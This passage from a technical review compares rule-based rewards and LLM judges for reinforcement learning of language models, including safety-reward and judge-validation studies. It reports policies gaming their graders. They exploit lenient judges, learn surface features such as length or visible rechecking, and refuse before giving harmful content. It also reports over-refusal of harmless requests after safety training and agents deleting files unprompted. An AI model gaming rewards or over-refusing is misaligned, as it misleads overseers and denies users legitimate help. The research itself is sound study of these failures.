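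Fixed rules graded the answers with a set form, and GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the training, graded the rest. For each run, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same benchmarks, which probably inflates all the scores somewhat. The judge accounts for only part of the gain. A rule could check about 61 percent of the criteria in a large sample, and the new reward also included a gate on essential criteria.

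Yu and colleagues divide the work between a model and a rule in a way that would also suit the warfarin assistant. For a checkable criterion, a language model only copies the relevant value out of the answer, and a rule compares it with the key. The model is not given the key, because it might then report a warning that is in the key but missing from the answer. To measure this risk, the researchers tested the scoring model on ordinary answers and on answers designed to mislead it. The last two columns show how often it gave undeserved credit, in percent.

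| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Answers with no final answer | Adversarial answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule compares, key hidden from the model | 95.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Rule compares, key visible to the model | 94.6 | 15.7 | 22.4 |
| Model decides without the rule | 95.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 |

Removing the rule barely changed accuracy on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to keep it. The differences on misleading answers are a few points, but training would push the policy towards the answers that earn undeserved credit.

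Han and colleagues compared a reward based only on test results and answer checks with their full reward, which also includes the quality of the reasoning multiplied by its usefulness to a second model. The full reward raised each of the three policies' average scores by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and by 0.8 to 4.5 on maths. These scores came from code tests and answer keys, so a biased evaluator can't explain the gains. But the added term combines quality with usefulness, which is measured without a judge as the change in the second model's success rate. A run with usefulness alone would be needed to show what the quality score adds.

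### Safety rewards for agents

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards for agents that use tools. The first is a simple rule that gives the agent full marks for calling any tool on a harmless request, or for refusing a harmful one without calling a tool. On ambiguous requests, the agent must call at least one tool, and only tools from a safe list. The second reward comes from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that labels the whole attempt safe or unsafe. The third, RUBAS, scores tool choice, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness separately, using criteria that GPT-5.1 writes for each task.

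RUBAS uses a model to decide whether the agent refused, but all its other checks are ordinary programs. The experiment therefore compares crude rules and a single model verdict with much finer rules. The table shows average risk on four safety benchmarks (lower is better) and accuracy on a function-calling test (higher is better).

| Reward | Qwen3-8B: risk | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: risk | Qwen3-14B: accuracy |
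| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 52.7 | 83.7 | 54.8 | 85.3 |
| Simple rule | 24.2 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 81.2 |
| Safety classifier | 26.0 | 79.2 | 27.7 | 82.3 |
| RUBAS | 15.9 | 79.5 | 24.8 | 82.5 |

With both models, the classifier did slightly worse on safety than the simple rule. With the smaller model, RUBAS was much safer than both the classifier and the rule, but with the larger model it was only 1.6 points better than the rule. In one case study, when a user asked to "clear unnecessary files", most of the other trained agents deleted files, while the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation.

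The results for a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, show why a safety score is not enough on its own. Training lowered the model's average risk from 37.1 to 24.6 with the simple rule and to 20.7 with the classifier, but in both cases its accuracy at function calling fell to zero. It had started to repeat text or stopped issuing tool calls, which left it little opportunity to do harm. Two further training runs with each reward ended the same way. The RUBAS version kept working, with a risk of 28.2 and an accuracy of 71.0.

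Loye and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model with each of the four parts of their reward removed in turn. Without the checks on the final response, its safety score fell by 12.0 points. Without the checks on tool arguments, safety rose by 6.2 points but function calling fell by 3.8, so dropping those checks on the basis of safety alone would have made the agent less useful.

### Judges in place of a rule for computer tasks

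Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. The benchmark OSWorld supplies a program that checks whether each task succeeded, and developers often use such checks as the reward. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced these checks with judges and trained two policies with GRPO on tasks in a web browser, a presentation program and the operating system. The table shows the average success rate on new tasks, in percent.

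| Training reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9 | 30.2 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5 | 25.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0 | 31.6 |

The evaluation used OSWorld's own rules, which should favour the policy trained on them, so SeekJudge's lead is more convincing. The results for the other two judges show that replacing a rule with a judge is risky. Both did about as well as the rules or slightly better with one policy, and about 5 points worse with the other.

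SeekJudge's 5.1-point lead on UI-TARS probably isn't due to chance, but its 1.5-point lead on Qwen3-VL easily could be. From repeated runs, Wan and colleagues estimate a standard error of 1.15 points for a difference averaged over both policies and all three kinds of task. For one policy, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

The rule-trained policies did best on the training tasks, where the Qwen3-VL policy succeeded 56.2 percent of the time when trained with rules and 48.9 percent when trained with SeekJudge. There were only 12 to 24 training tasks of each kind, so the rule-trained policies may have learned solutions that don't carry over to other tasks. SeekJudge also gives a graded score and marks every step, so some of its advantage may come from more detailed feedback. The rules also make mistakes. On another benchmark, a Codex judge disagreed with the rules on 71 of about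 1,000 attempts, and people who rechecked those cases blind sided with the judge more often than with the rules.

### A judge that trained a worse agent

An LLM judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict what will happen after each action, before it learns to complete tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent might predict what it will see on a countertop. The simulation then shows what is there, which serves as the correct answer.

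The main reward is 1 if the embeddings of the predicted and actual text are close enough, and 0 otherwise. A model computes the embeddings, but a fixed formula compares them. Two other versions used Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the agent, as a judge that read both texts and gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 1. Another version rewarded only correct formatting, to test whether that and practice could explain the gains. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and in τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service.

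| Training reward | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Judge, yes or no | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 3.6 | 33.7 |
| Embedding comparison | 32.6 | 38.8 |

Format-only training barely helped, and the yes-or-no judge did no better. The graded judge left the ALFWorld agent much worse than before training. The researchers found that the judge gave high scores to predictions that showed no real understanding of the simulation. Graded ratings often produced better policies in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. But here partial credit seems to have given the policy more ways to exploit the judge, at least in ALFWorld, where the agent was an older and weaker model.

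The judge may not be the only cause of the collapse. The ALFWorld agent also fell to 2.9 percent with the embedding comparison when the researchers stopped filtering out most of the easy training examples, so the set-up was fragile even without the judge. With the filter, training with the embedding comparison improved the predictions themselves. In ALFWorld, annotators who didn't know which model had written each prediction accepted 11 percent before training and 67 percent afterwards. In τ²-Bench, they accepted 13 percent before and 61 percent afterwards.

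Rewarding success directly works far better when the environment provides a way to measure it. In ALFWorld, a policy rewarded only for completing tasks reached a success rate of 81.0 percent. Training the policy on predictions before applying that reward raised the rate to 87.9 percent.

### The comparisons side by side

| Task | Rewards compared | What improved | What worsened | Who graded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
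| General written answers (Li and colleagues) | Two similarity measures, a reward model, PrefBERT | Human rating with PrefBERT, 3.21 to 3.36 | Human rating with the reward model, 3.21 to 2.55 | Four of the researchers; GPT-4 |
| Medical exam questions (Tanna and Jindal) | Judge, concept overlap, both | Exact match with both, 0.700 against 0.667 for the judge alone | Overlap alone did worst, 0.592 | String matching |
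| Logic puzzles (*Rubric as Reward*) | Five conditions, from checked to judged criteria | Accuracy with checked criteria, by 6.6 points | Qualities that need judgement | Answer key for accuracy |
| Questions about images (Yu and colleagues) | Final answer only, or with a rubric | Average score, by 0.8 to 1.7 points | A few separate benchmarks | Fixed rules; GPT-4o-mini |
| Reasoning for code and maths (Han and colleagues) | Checks only, or with quality × usefulness | Code by 2.0–2.6 points, maths by 0.8–4.5 | No benchmark average | Code tests and answer keys |
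| Safety of tool-using agents (Loye and colleagues) | Simple rule, classifier, detailed checks | Risk with detailed checks, 52.7 to 15.9 (8B model) | Function calling, 83.7 to 79.5 | Safety and function-calling benchmarks |
| Computer tasks (Wan and colleagues) | OSWorld's rules, three judges | New tasks with SeekJudge, by 5.1 and 1.5 points | New tasks with the other judges, by about 5 points on one policy | OSWorld's rules |
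| Household tasks (*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*) | Format, judge, embedding comparison | Success with the comparison, 13.0 to 32.6 percent | Success with the graded judge, 13.0 to 3.6 percent | The simulation |

### When a judge is worth adding

A judge is most useful when the rules miss something important. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic problems with a reward for the right answer in the right format. Correct answers rose from 46.0 to 91.3 percent, but the reasoning often contained invalid steps. A solver can check those steps in logic, but it can't check whether an explanation of the warfarin risk is sound and clear to a worried patient, so a judge or some other learned score has to supply that part of the reward.

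For short answers with a known solution, a judge may add expense without improving training. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) trains a model to zoom in on parts of an image before answering. A judge's verdict on correctness and a measure of string similarity worked about equally well as rewards, which the researchers attribute to the short answers. A judge also adds little to a combined reward when its scores are saturated, meaning that nearly every answer gets the same high mark. Even with longer answers, Jiang and colleagues' keyword rules trained better policies than a GPT-4o-mini judge with a checklist, including on benchmarks graded partly by judges.

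In each harmful case, the policy could raise its score through a feature that is easy to produce, such as length for Li and colleagues' reward model. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version of this on problems with known answers. Rubric scores reward visible effort such as rechecking and self-correction, so a model can learn to show these behaviors without solving more problems. The proposed fix is to compute separate advantages for the answer and the rubric before adding them, much as GDPO does.

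For the warfarin assistant, these results support using rules to check the tool call and the list of warnings, and a judge for the explanation. None of the experiments tests exactly that combination on long medical advice. Tanna and Jindal's experiment comes closest, but its answers are short and its judge formula is doubtful.

### Cost

Few of these studies report how much time or compute a run took. Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter policy took ten hours longer to train with the reward model than with the other rewards, and their 1.5-billion-parameter policy took seven hours longer. Li and colleagues attribute the extra time to the long answers the reward encouraged, since a policy that writes three times as much takes longer to generate its training answers. A biased reward can therefore make training slower as well as less effective.

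A larger judge can add little training time when the policy is small. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports training a half-billion-parameter policy on grade-school maths with eight GPUs. Training took 88 minutes with a 4-billion-parameter judge. It took 84 minutes to reach the same performance with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and a penalty on large gradients, which makes the policy less prone to exploiting the judge.

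With computer-use agents, the graphics processors are idle while the software carries out each click. Wan and colleagues use this time to have the judge summarise the steps already taken, so that only the final verdict remains when the attempt ends. Their judge has 9 billion parameters, and they estimate that it costs hundreds of times less than a large commercial model.

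## Checking both kinds of reward against people

Fixed rules and judges go wrong in different ways, so a developer has to check each against people separately. For safety recall, the developer needs to check whether the list of required points is right, whether the program recognises a point when it is worded differently, and whether experts prefer higher-scoring answers. For a judge, the checks are how often it agrees with experts on each criterion and whether its errors are mostly in the same direction. Training changes the answers, so the developer also has to test whether that agreement lasts.

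### The list and the matcher

To check the warfarin list's four warnings, the developer can ask two pharmacists to write their own lists without seeing it, then discuss every warning that appears on only one list. This can reveal missing warnings that someone reviewing the finished list might not think of. The medical students who checked a tenth of Khosravi and colleagues' cases reviewed finished ones.

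To test the matcher, people mark which warnings each answer in a sample contains, and the developer compares their marks with the program's. Let *R* be the true share of required warnings in the answers, *s* the share of those that the matcher finds, and *f* the share of absent warnings that it wrongly reports as present. The measured recall is then

$$R_{\text{measured}} = sR + f(1-R)$$

If the answers contain 75 percent of the warnings, with *s* at 0.80 and *f* at 0.05, the measured recall is 0.61. During training, the policy may learn the exact wording of the key, which raises *s* to 1 and the measured recall to 0.76, although the answers contain no more warnings than before. The developer therefore has to repeat the test on the trained policy's answers. The sample should include paraphrases, and denials such as "this does not cause bleeding".

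### When checked fields improve and experts prefer the other model

A rule can work exactly as intended and still reward something that experts don't value much. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, tested this with 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. They first trained an open medical model on worked examples to write a diagnosis, a treatment plan and the reasoning behind them. They then trained this supervised model further with GRPO, using the reward

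$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{regimen}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{dose}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{treatment}}$$

The four scores compared the model's answer with the doctor's recorded decisions on the type of infertility, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries, the starting dose and the treatment method. A dose within 25 units of the recorded one earned full credit, and one within 50 units earned half. The reward did not depend on the reasoning.

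| Measure (821 test cases) | Supervised model | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of infertility, accuracy | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Treatment method, accuracy | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen, accuracy | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| Average of the three | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| Starting dose, average error | 43.9 units | 44.9 units |

GRPO's average was less than half a point higher than the supervised model's. The whole lead came from the treatment method, where the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The supervised model did better on the regimen and the dose.

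Two specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 of the cases without knowing which system had written each answer. For each case, they saw an answer from each model and a third that gave the treating doctor's recorded plan, with reasoning drafted by GPT-4o and edited by specialists. They chose the supervised model's answer as the best in 51.2 percent of reviews, the GRPO model's in 26.2 percent and the recorded plan in 22.6 percent. They also rated the supervised model slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09), though neither difference was significant after correction. But they found unsupported statements in fewer of the GRPO model's answers (15 percent, against 18.5 percent for the supervised model).

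Liu and colleagues describe an "alignment paradox", in which training improves the measured outcomes but worsens the reasoning that doctors rely on. The automatic gains are too small to be strong evidence of a paradox. The study gives better evidence that the checked fields had little to do with what the specialists valued. The specialists' feasibility ratings differed by at most 0.07 points between cases where the model got the dose, regimen or treatment right and cases where it got it wrong. The specialists also chose the recorded plan, which served as the answer key, less often than either model's answer.

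The preference is uncertain because the two specialists gave the same rating only 41 percent of the time. In direct comparisons, one preferred the supervised model to the GRPO model in 77.5 percent of cases and the other did in 54 percent, so a study with only the second specialist would have found almost no difference. The records also came from one hospital, and another might reasonably have chosen different treatments.

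Automatic measures of writing can mislead in a similar way. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote et al., 2026) compared two tools that advise patients on how urgently they need emergency care. The first left the whole assessment to a language model. The second used a statistical model and a fixed series of questions, and its answers were shorter. The second tool scored higher on a standard readability formula (87.0 against 72.9), but clinicians rated the first tool clearer (5.98 against 4.96 out of 6). The clinicians knew which tool had written each answer, which may have widened the gap. Still, the formula's scores had almost no correlation with their ratings from case to case.

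### Agreement criterion by criterion

To validate a judge for the warfarin assistant, pharmacists would mark a sample of answers against the rubric, and the developer would compare their marks with the judge's on each criterion. A judge can have a high overall rate of agreement and still be useless. If 90 percent of answers mention the signs that call for urgent help, a judge that always marks that criterion as met will agree with the pharmacists on 90 percent of the answers but miss every omission.

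Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement *p*<sub>e</sub> expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A judge that always marks the criterion as met would agree with the pharmacists 90 percent of the time by chance, so observed and chance agreement are both 0.9 and kappa is 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculated the agreement rate and kappa for 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that people have compared, the judges agreed with people 79 to 85 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it, because 85 percent agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest is probably because the agreement rate leaves out the pairs that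 people called ties.

Kappa can also make agreement look worse than it is. When nearly all ratings fall on the same one or two values, chance agreement is high and a few differences can bring kappa close to zero. The infertility specialists had a kappa of 0.05, although 93.7 percent of their ratings were within one point of each other. It is therefore better to report how many times the judge marked each criterion as met when it was unmet, and as unmet when it was met.

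A judge's result on one benchmark poorly predicts its result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge in many of the experiments with rubrics, ranked 19th and 17th on the same benchmarks. A developer therefore needs figures for the judge's agreement with people on the prompts and criteria used in training.

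Those figures should also show whether the judge can rank answers to the same prompt, because GRPO uses only that comparison. In Heerschap and colleagues' study, a GPT-5.2 judge ranked the two triage tools in the same order as the clinicians did. Within each tool, however, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the clinicians' averaged only 0.19 across the rated qualities, even with negative correlations counted as positive. The clinicians gave mostly high ratings, which limits how strong a correlation can be. Giving the judge reference answers written by clinicians raised the correlation for the appropriateness of one tool's recommendations from 0.31 to 0.73, but raised the correlation for fluency only from 0.01 to 0.05.

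### Consistent judges that are wrong

Developers sometimes test a judge by running it twice on the same answers. This measures reliability, which is whether the judge repeats its verdict, but not validity, which is whether the verdict reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. For example, a judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly reliable but has no validity.

In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992. But when shown every pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller position bias. A fixed procedure can also be consistent but inaccurate. When Heerschap and colleagues repeated cases, the triage tool with the statistical model gave the same urgency level every time, while the other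 tool gave its most common level in 85 percent of runs. But on 10,030 hospital records, the more consistent tool matched the recorded urgency less often (42.8 against 57.5 percent) and underestimated it more than twice as often.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a judge on two measures. *Invariance* is the share of harmless edits, such as a change of clause order, that leave the verdict the same. *Sensitivity* is the share of meaning-changing edits that alter the verdict. A developer needs both measures because a judge that gives every text the same mark scores 1 on invariance and 0 on sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit gets the reverse scores.

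The study tested seven judges on whether they could tell when scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits widened the scope of a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by removing "may". People decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict. With invariance set to at least 0.90 for every judge, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdict. All seven detected changes in scope more often than changes in certainty. For the warfarin assistant, missed changes in certainty may be the greater danger. A judge might detect that "a single tablet may be harmless for some people" has become "may be harmless for most people", but miss a change to "is harmless for some people".

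Agreement with existing human labels does not necessarily show that a judge assesses the content of answers. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors given only surface features of each pair of answers could reproduce 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that responds to the same features would therefore agree with many of those votes.

### Planting known errors

To test whether a judge notices errors, a developer needs enough answers that contain them. If 5 percent of the policy's answers omit the bleeding warning, a sample of 200 contains only about ten that test whether the judge catches the omission. The developer can get more test cases by taking answers that experts have approved and putting one error into each.

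Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, did this for agents that look up patient records and place medical orders in a simulated hospital system. She began with 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error of a known type, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. Six judges assessed the originals and the copies separately, and she measured

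$$\Delta = \frac{b_{\text{faulty only}} - b_{\text{correct only}}}{n}$$

Here *b*<sub>faulty only</sub> is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, *b*<sub>correct only</sub> is the number in which it flags only the correct one, and *n* is the total number of pairs. A judge that flags everything gets a Δ of 0.

The judges' performance depended heavily on what they could see. When they saw only the final answer, Δ was about zero for errors that left that answer unchanged, and they flagged 56 percent of the correct runs. When they also saw the tool calls, the returned records and the agent's reasoning, Δ reached 0.75 across all errors, and they flagged 6 percent of the correct runs. Much of the improvement came from the records. The agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. Likewise, a judge that reads only the reply about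 warfarin cannot tell whether the policy looked up the two drugs.

The table shows the percentage of errors caught by the benchmark's own grader, by a rule-based checker and by a majority of the six judges.

| Planted error | Benchmark grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped laboratory check | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 100 | 0 | 100 |
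| Right number, wrong unit | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misreported value | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| All eight types | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The grader needs a reference solution for each task, and it accepted all 38 runs with a skipped check. The rule-based checker and the judges often missed different errors, so combining them caught 97 percent of the errors. That figure makes the combination look better than it is, because Ghafouri had used the checker to select the correct runs, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

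The judges did worst on misreported values. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts that had passed a faulty run, the judge's explanation stated that the reported value contradicted the record. MedGemma, a judge with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size missed none. All of these errors are artificial and concern actions in a records system, so the percentages do not carry over to written advice, but the method can still be used there. For the warfarin assistant, the developer could delete one warning from an approved answer, replace ibuprofen with paracetamol in another and reverse the meaning of a third, then add harmless edits as controls.

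### Four stages for checking a safety judge

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked a judge's errors through training with an exploitation rate and a panel of reference judges. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a procedure that also includes people. They applied it to Jev, a commercial judge that returns only the probability that a response is harmful. The policy's reward on harmful prompts was 1 minus that probability.

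- **Threshold.** The developer finds the lowest confidence at which at least 95 percent of the judge's verdicts are right. On 100 labelled examples this was 0.93, so a verdict counted as confident if the probability of harm was at least 0.93 or at most 0.07.
- **Offline checks.** The judge assesses responses that people have already labelled, which shows how often it is confidently wrong and in which direction.
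- **Measurement during training.** Two other judges, which never affect the reward, track the harmful responses that the training judge confidently passes.
- **Human audit.** People label a sample of responses from late in training.

In the offline checks, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. This is probably partly because most of the 1,609 responses were harmless, so most confident verdicts were passes, and a wrong pass is always missed harm. Only about 2 percent of some 1,300 confident verdicts were wrong, which easily satisfies the 95 percent rule, but those errors made up 11.2 percent of all harmful responses. Developers often save money by sending only a judge's uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge, which would never see these 30 responses. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 cut the misses to 1.9 percent of harmful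 responses, but would have sent 63 percent of all responses to the stronger judge.

For the measurement during training, Lee and colleagues distinguish the share of harm that the judge passes from the amount:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{harmful responses confidently passed}}{\text{all harmful responses}}$$

$$\text{amount} = \frac{\text{harmful responses confidently passed}}{\text{all responses to harmful prompts}}$$

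The amount equals the share multiplied by the proportion of responses that are harmful. In one run with Llama-3.1-8B, that proportion fell from 10.3 to 3.0 percent. The share rose from 14.3 to 18.1 percent, while the amount fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent. Training reduced both the harm that Jev detected and the harm it missed, but the detected harm fell faster, so Jev missed a larger fraction of what remained. Tracking only the share would have suggested that the policy was learning to evade the judge.

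A run passes this stage if the amount falls by more than chance could explain, and fails if it rises by that much. Otherwise, the decision passes to the human audit. With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. The researchers also tried rounding the probability, so that a response earned 1 if harm was less likely than not and 0 otherwise. In two runs with this reward, the amount rose from 2.41 to 3.93 percent and from 2.00 to 3.74 percent. Both resulting models still did better than the untrained model on HarmBench, a test of whether a model carries out harmful requests, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have accepted the rounded reward.

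Measuring with two judges also proved worthwhile. When WildGuard, an open safety classifier, supplied the reward, one judge's scores showed no significant change in harmful responses, but the other's showed a rise from 0.95 to 2.01 percent in one run. Most of the responses behind that rise began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway.

For the audit, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two runs with the unrounded reward. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these that one of the measuring judges had flagged, and the final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3 percent of the 60. The measuring judges had therefore greatly overstated the undetected harm. Of all 200 responses, people labelled ten that Jev had confidently passed as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of these ten, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught only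 the same one.

This is weak evidence of a blind spot that all the judges share, because the two people agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.21), and none of the ten was called harmful by both. The stronger judges may have agreed with the person who saw no harm. The offline checks give better evidence of shared errors. Another safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed, when about three would be expected if their errors were independent.

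A judge's supplier can release a new version at any time. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the offline checks after each update, and repeating the measurement in any training run that uses the new version. Running a newer Jev on all 4,324 offline items cost 14 cents. The newer version agreed with the old one on at least 98 percent of them and had almost the same number of confident misses.

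### What the safety reward cost

On harmless prompts, the policy's reward depended only on not refusing. The trained Llama policies became safer, but at every checkpoint they lost to the original model on general helpfulness. By the end of the two main runs, their answers won only 22.7 and 34.1 percent of comparisons judged by another model, and their average length had fallen from 444 tokens to 183 and 283.

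The researchers then had Jev rate helpfulness from 0 to 4 on harmless prompts and changed the reward there to

$$r = \frac{\text{expected helpfulness}}{4} - p_{\text{refusal}}$$

The Llama policies now won 59.4 and 53.2 percent of comparisons with the original model. They also carried out at most 3.3 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 28.7 percent before training. The added term also raised the win rates of the Qwen2.5-7B policies from 16.8 and 19.7 percent to 44.1 and 46.5 percent, but both still did worse than the original model. One of the two Qwen policies refused 70.2 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 17.9 percent before training. A single helpfulness score would not have shown this, so a safety reward needs a separate check for unnecessary refusals.

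### When the experts disagree

These studies treat human judgements as the standard, although the people in them often disagreed. In Lee and colleagues' audit, one annotator's label settled most disagreements, which produced the figure of 13.3 percent. With the same labels, counting a response as harmful if either annotator thought so would have given 33.3 percent.

Disagreement between experts limits how closely any judge can match one of them. Suppose two pharmacists each mark 90 percent of criteria correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 82 percent of the criteria (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even a perfect judge would agree with either of them on only 90 percent. The developer should measure how often the experts agree with each other on each criterion before deciding whether a judge's agreement with them is low.

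How to handle a disagreement between experts also depends on its cause. If two pharmacists differ on whether an answer mentions black stools, one of them has probably misread it, and a second look can settle the question. If they differ on whether the warning is too alarming, neither may be wrong, and a reward that follows either pharmacist would train the policy to match one person's taste. The developer could reword such a criterion, give it less weight or leave it out. Any answer that either expert marks as dangerous is worth investigating.

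Experts may also be the wrong people to ask about some qualities. When Heerschap and colleagues had two graduate students without medical training rate the triage tools' conversations, their ratings barely correlated with the clinicians'. The students trusted the tool with fixed questions much less than the clinicians did, and found its language harder. Two students can't represent patients in general, but a pharmacist's opinion is weak evidence that a worried patient will understand an answer.

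### Rubrics that experts write

Experts can help shape the criteria before training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* shows a way to do this that takes little of their time. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained why some worked better than others. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. Before training, they compared the judge's scores with held-out expert grades. With a reward based only on search results, the trained model's queries found the answer among the top three results 71.9 percent of the time. Adding the rubric raised this to between 73.6 and 74.0 percent, depending on its weight.

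A check on a small number of examples can catch only large faults. If a judge agrees with the experts on 80 of 100 examples, the 95 percent confidence interval for its agreement rate runs from about 71 to 87 percent. With an interval that wide, it would be hard to tell a good rubric from a mediocre one.

A rubric is not valid just because experts wrote it, either. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, define seven areas that raters score from 1 to 5, with a separate flag for safety-critical errors. They state that nobody has yet tested whether raters agree when they use it, or whether its scores measure what they are meant to. If a developer changes the scoring rules after seeing some answers, Jiang and colleagues advise keeping the old ratings and rescoring every affected answer. The developer should then measure rater agreement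 on new answers, because the revised rules were written to fit the earlier answers.

### How many answers to audit

Suppose pharmacists audit 200 answers from the trained warfarin assistant and find that ten omit a required warning. The observed rate *p* is 5 percent. With *n* answers and *z* = 1.96, a standard 95 percent interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

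This gives a range of about 2.7 to 9.0 percent, so the true rate could be nearly twice the observed one. An audit of this size could not reliably distinguish a policy that omits a warning 4 percent of the time from one that omits it 7 percent of the time.

Even if an audit finds no errors, the true error rate may not be close to zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. For 60 answers, this chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.049, so an audit of 60 answers that finds no errors is still compatible with an error in about one answer in 20. To rule out a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the pharmacists would need 299 answers without an error.

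These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but several answers to one prompt tend to share mistakes. If each prompt supplies *m* answers and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With eight answers to each of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the 200 answers give about as much information as 44 independent ones. Reading one answer to each of 200 prompts takes the same time and gives a much narrower confidence interval.

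A random sample may contain few of the answers most likely to be wrong, such as those on which the rule and the judge disagree or whose reward rose sharply during training. The developer can audit more of these and then weight each group by its real frequency, but the estimate may then depend heavily on a few labels. In Lee and colleagues' audit, refusals made up 94.5 percent of the responses that both Jev and the measuring judge rated safe, but the annotators read only 15 of these refusals. None was harmful, and the weighted rate of harm for all the responses rated safe by both was 0.1 percent. On their own, 15 harmless refusals are compatible with a harm rate of up to 18 percent among refusals. The low estimate therefore depends on the assumption that refusals are harmless, which is usually reasonable but would have been wrong for the WildGuard policies that refused first and then complied.
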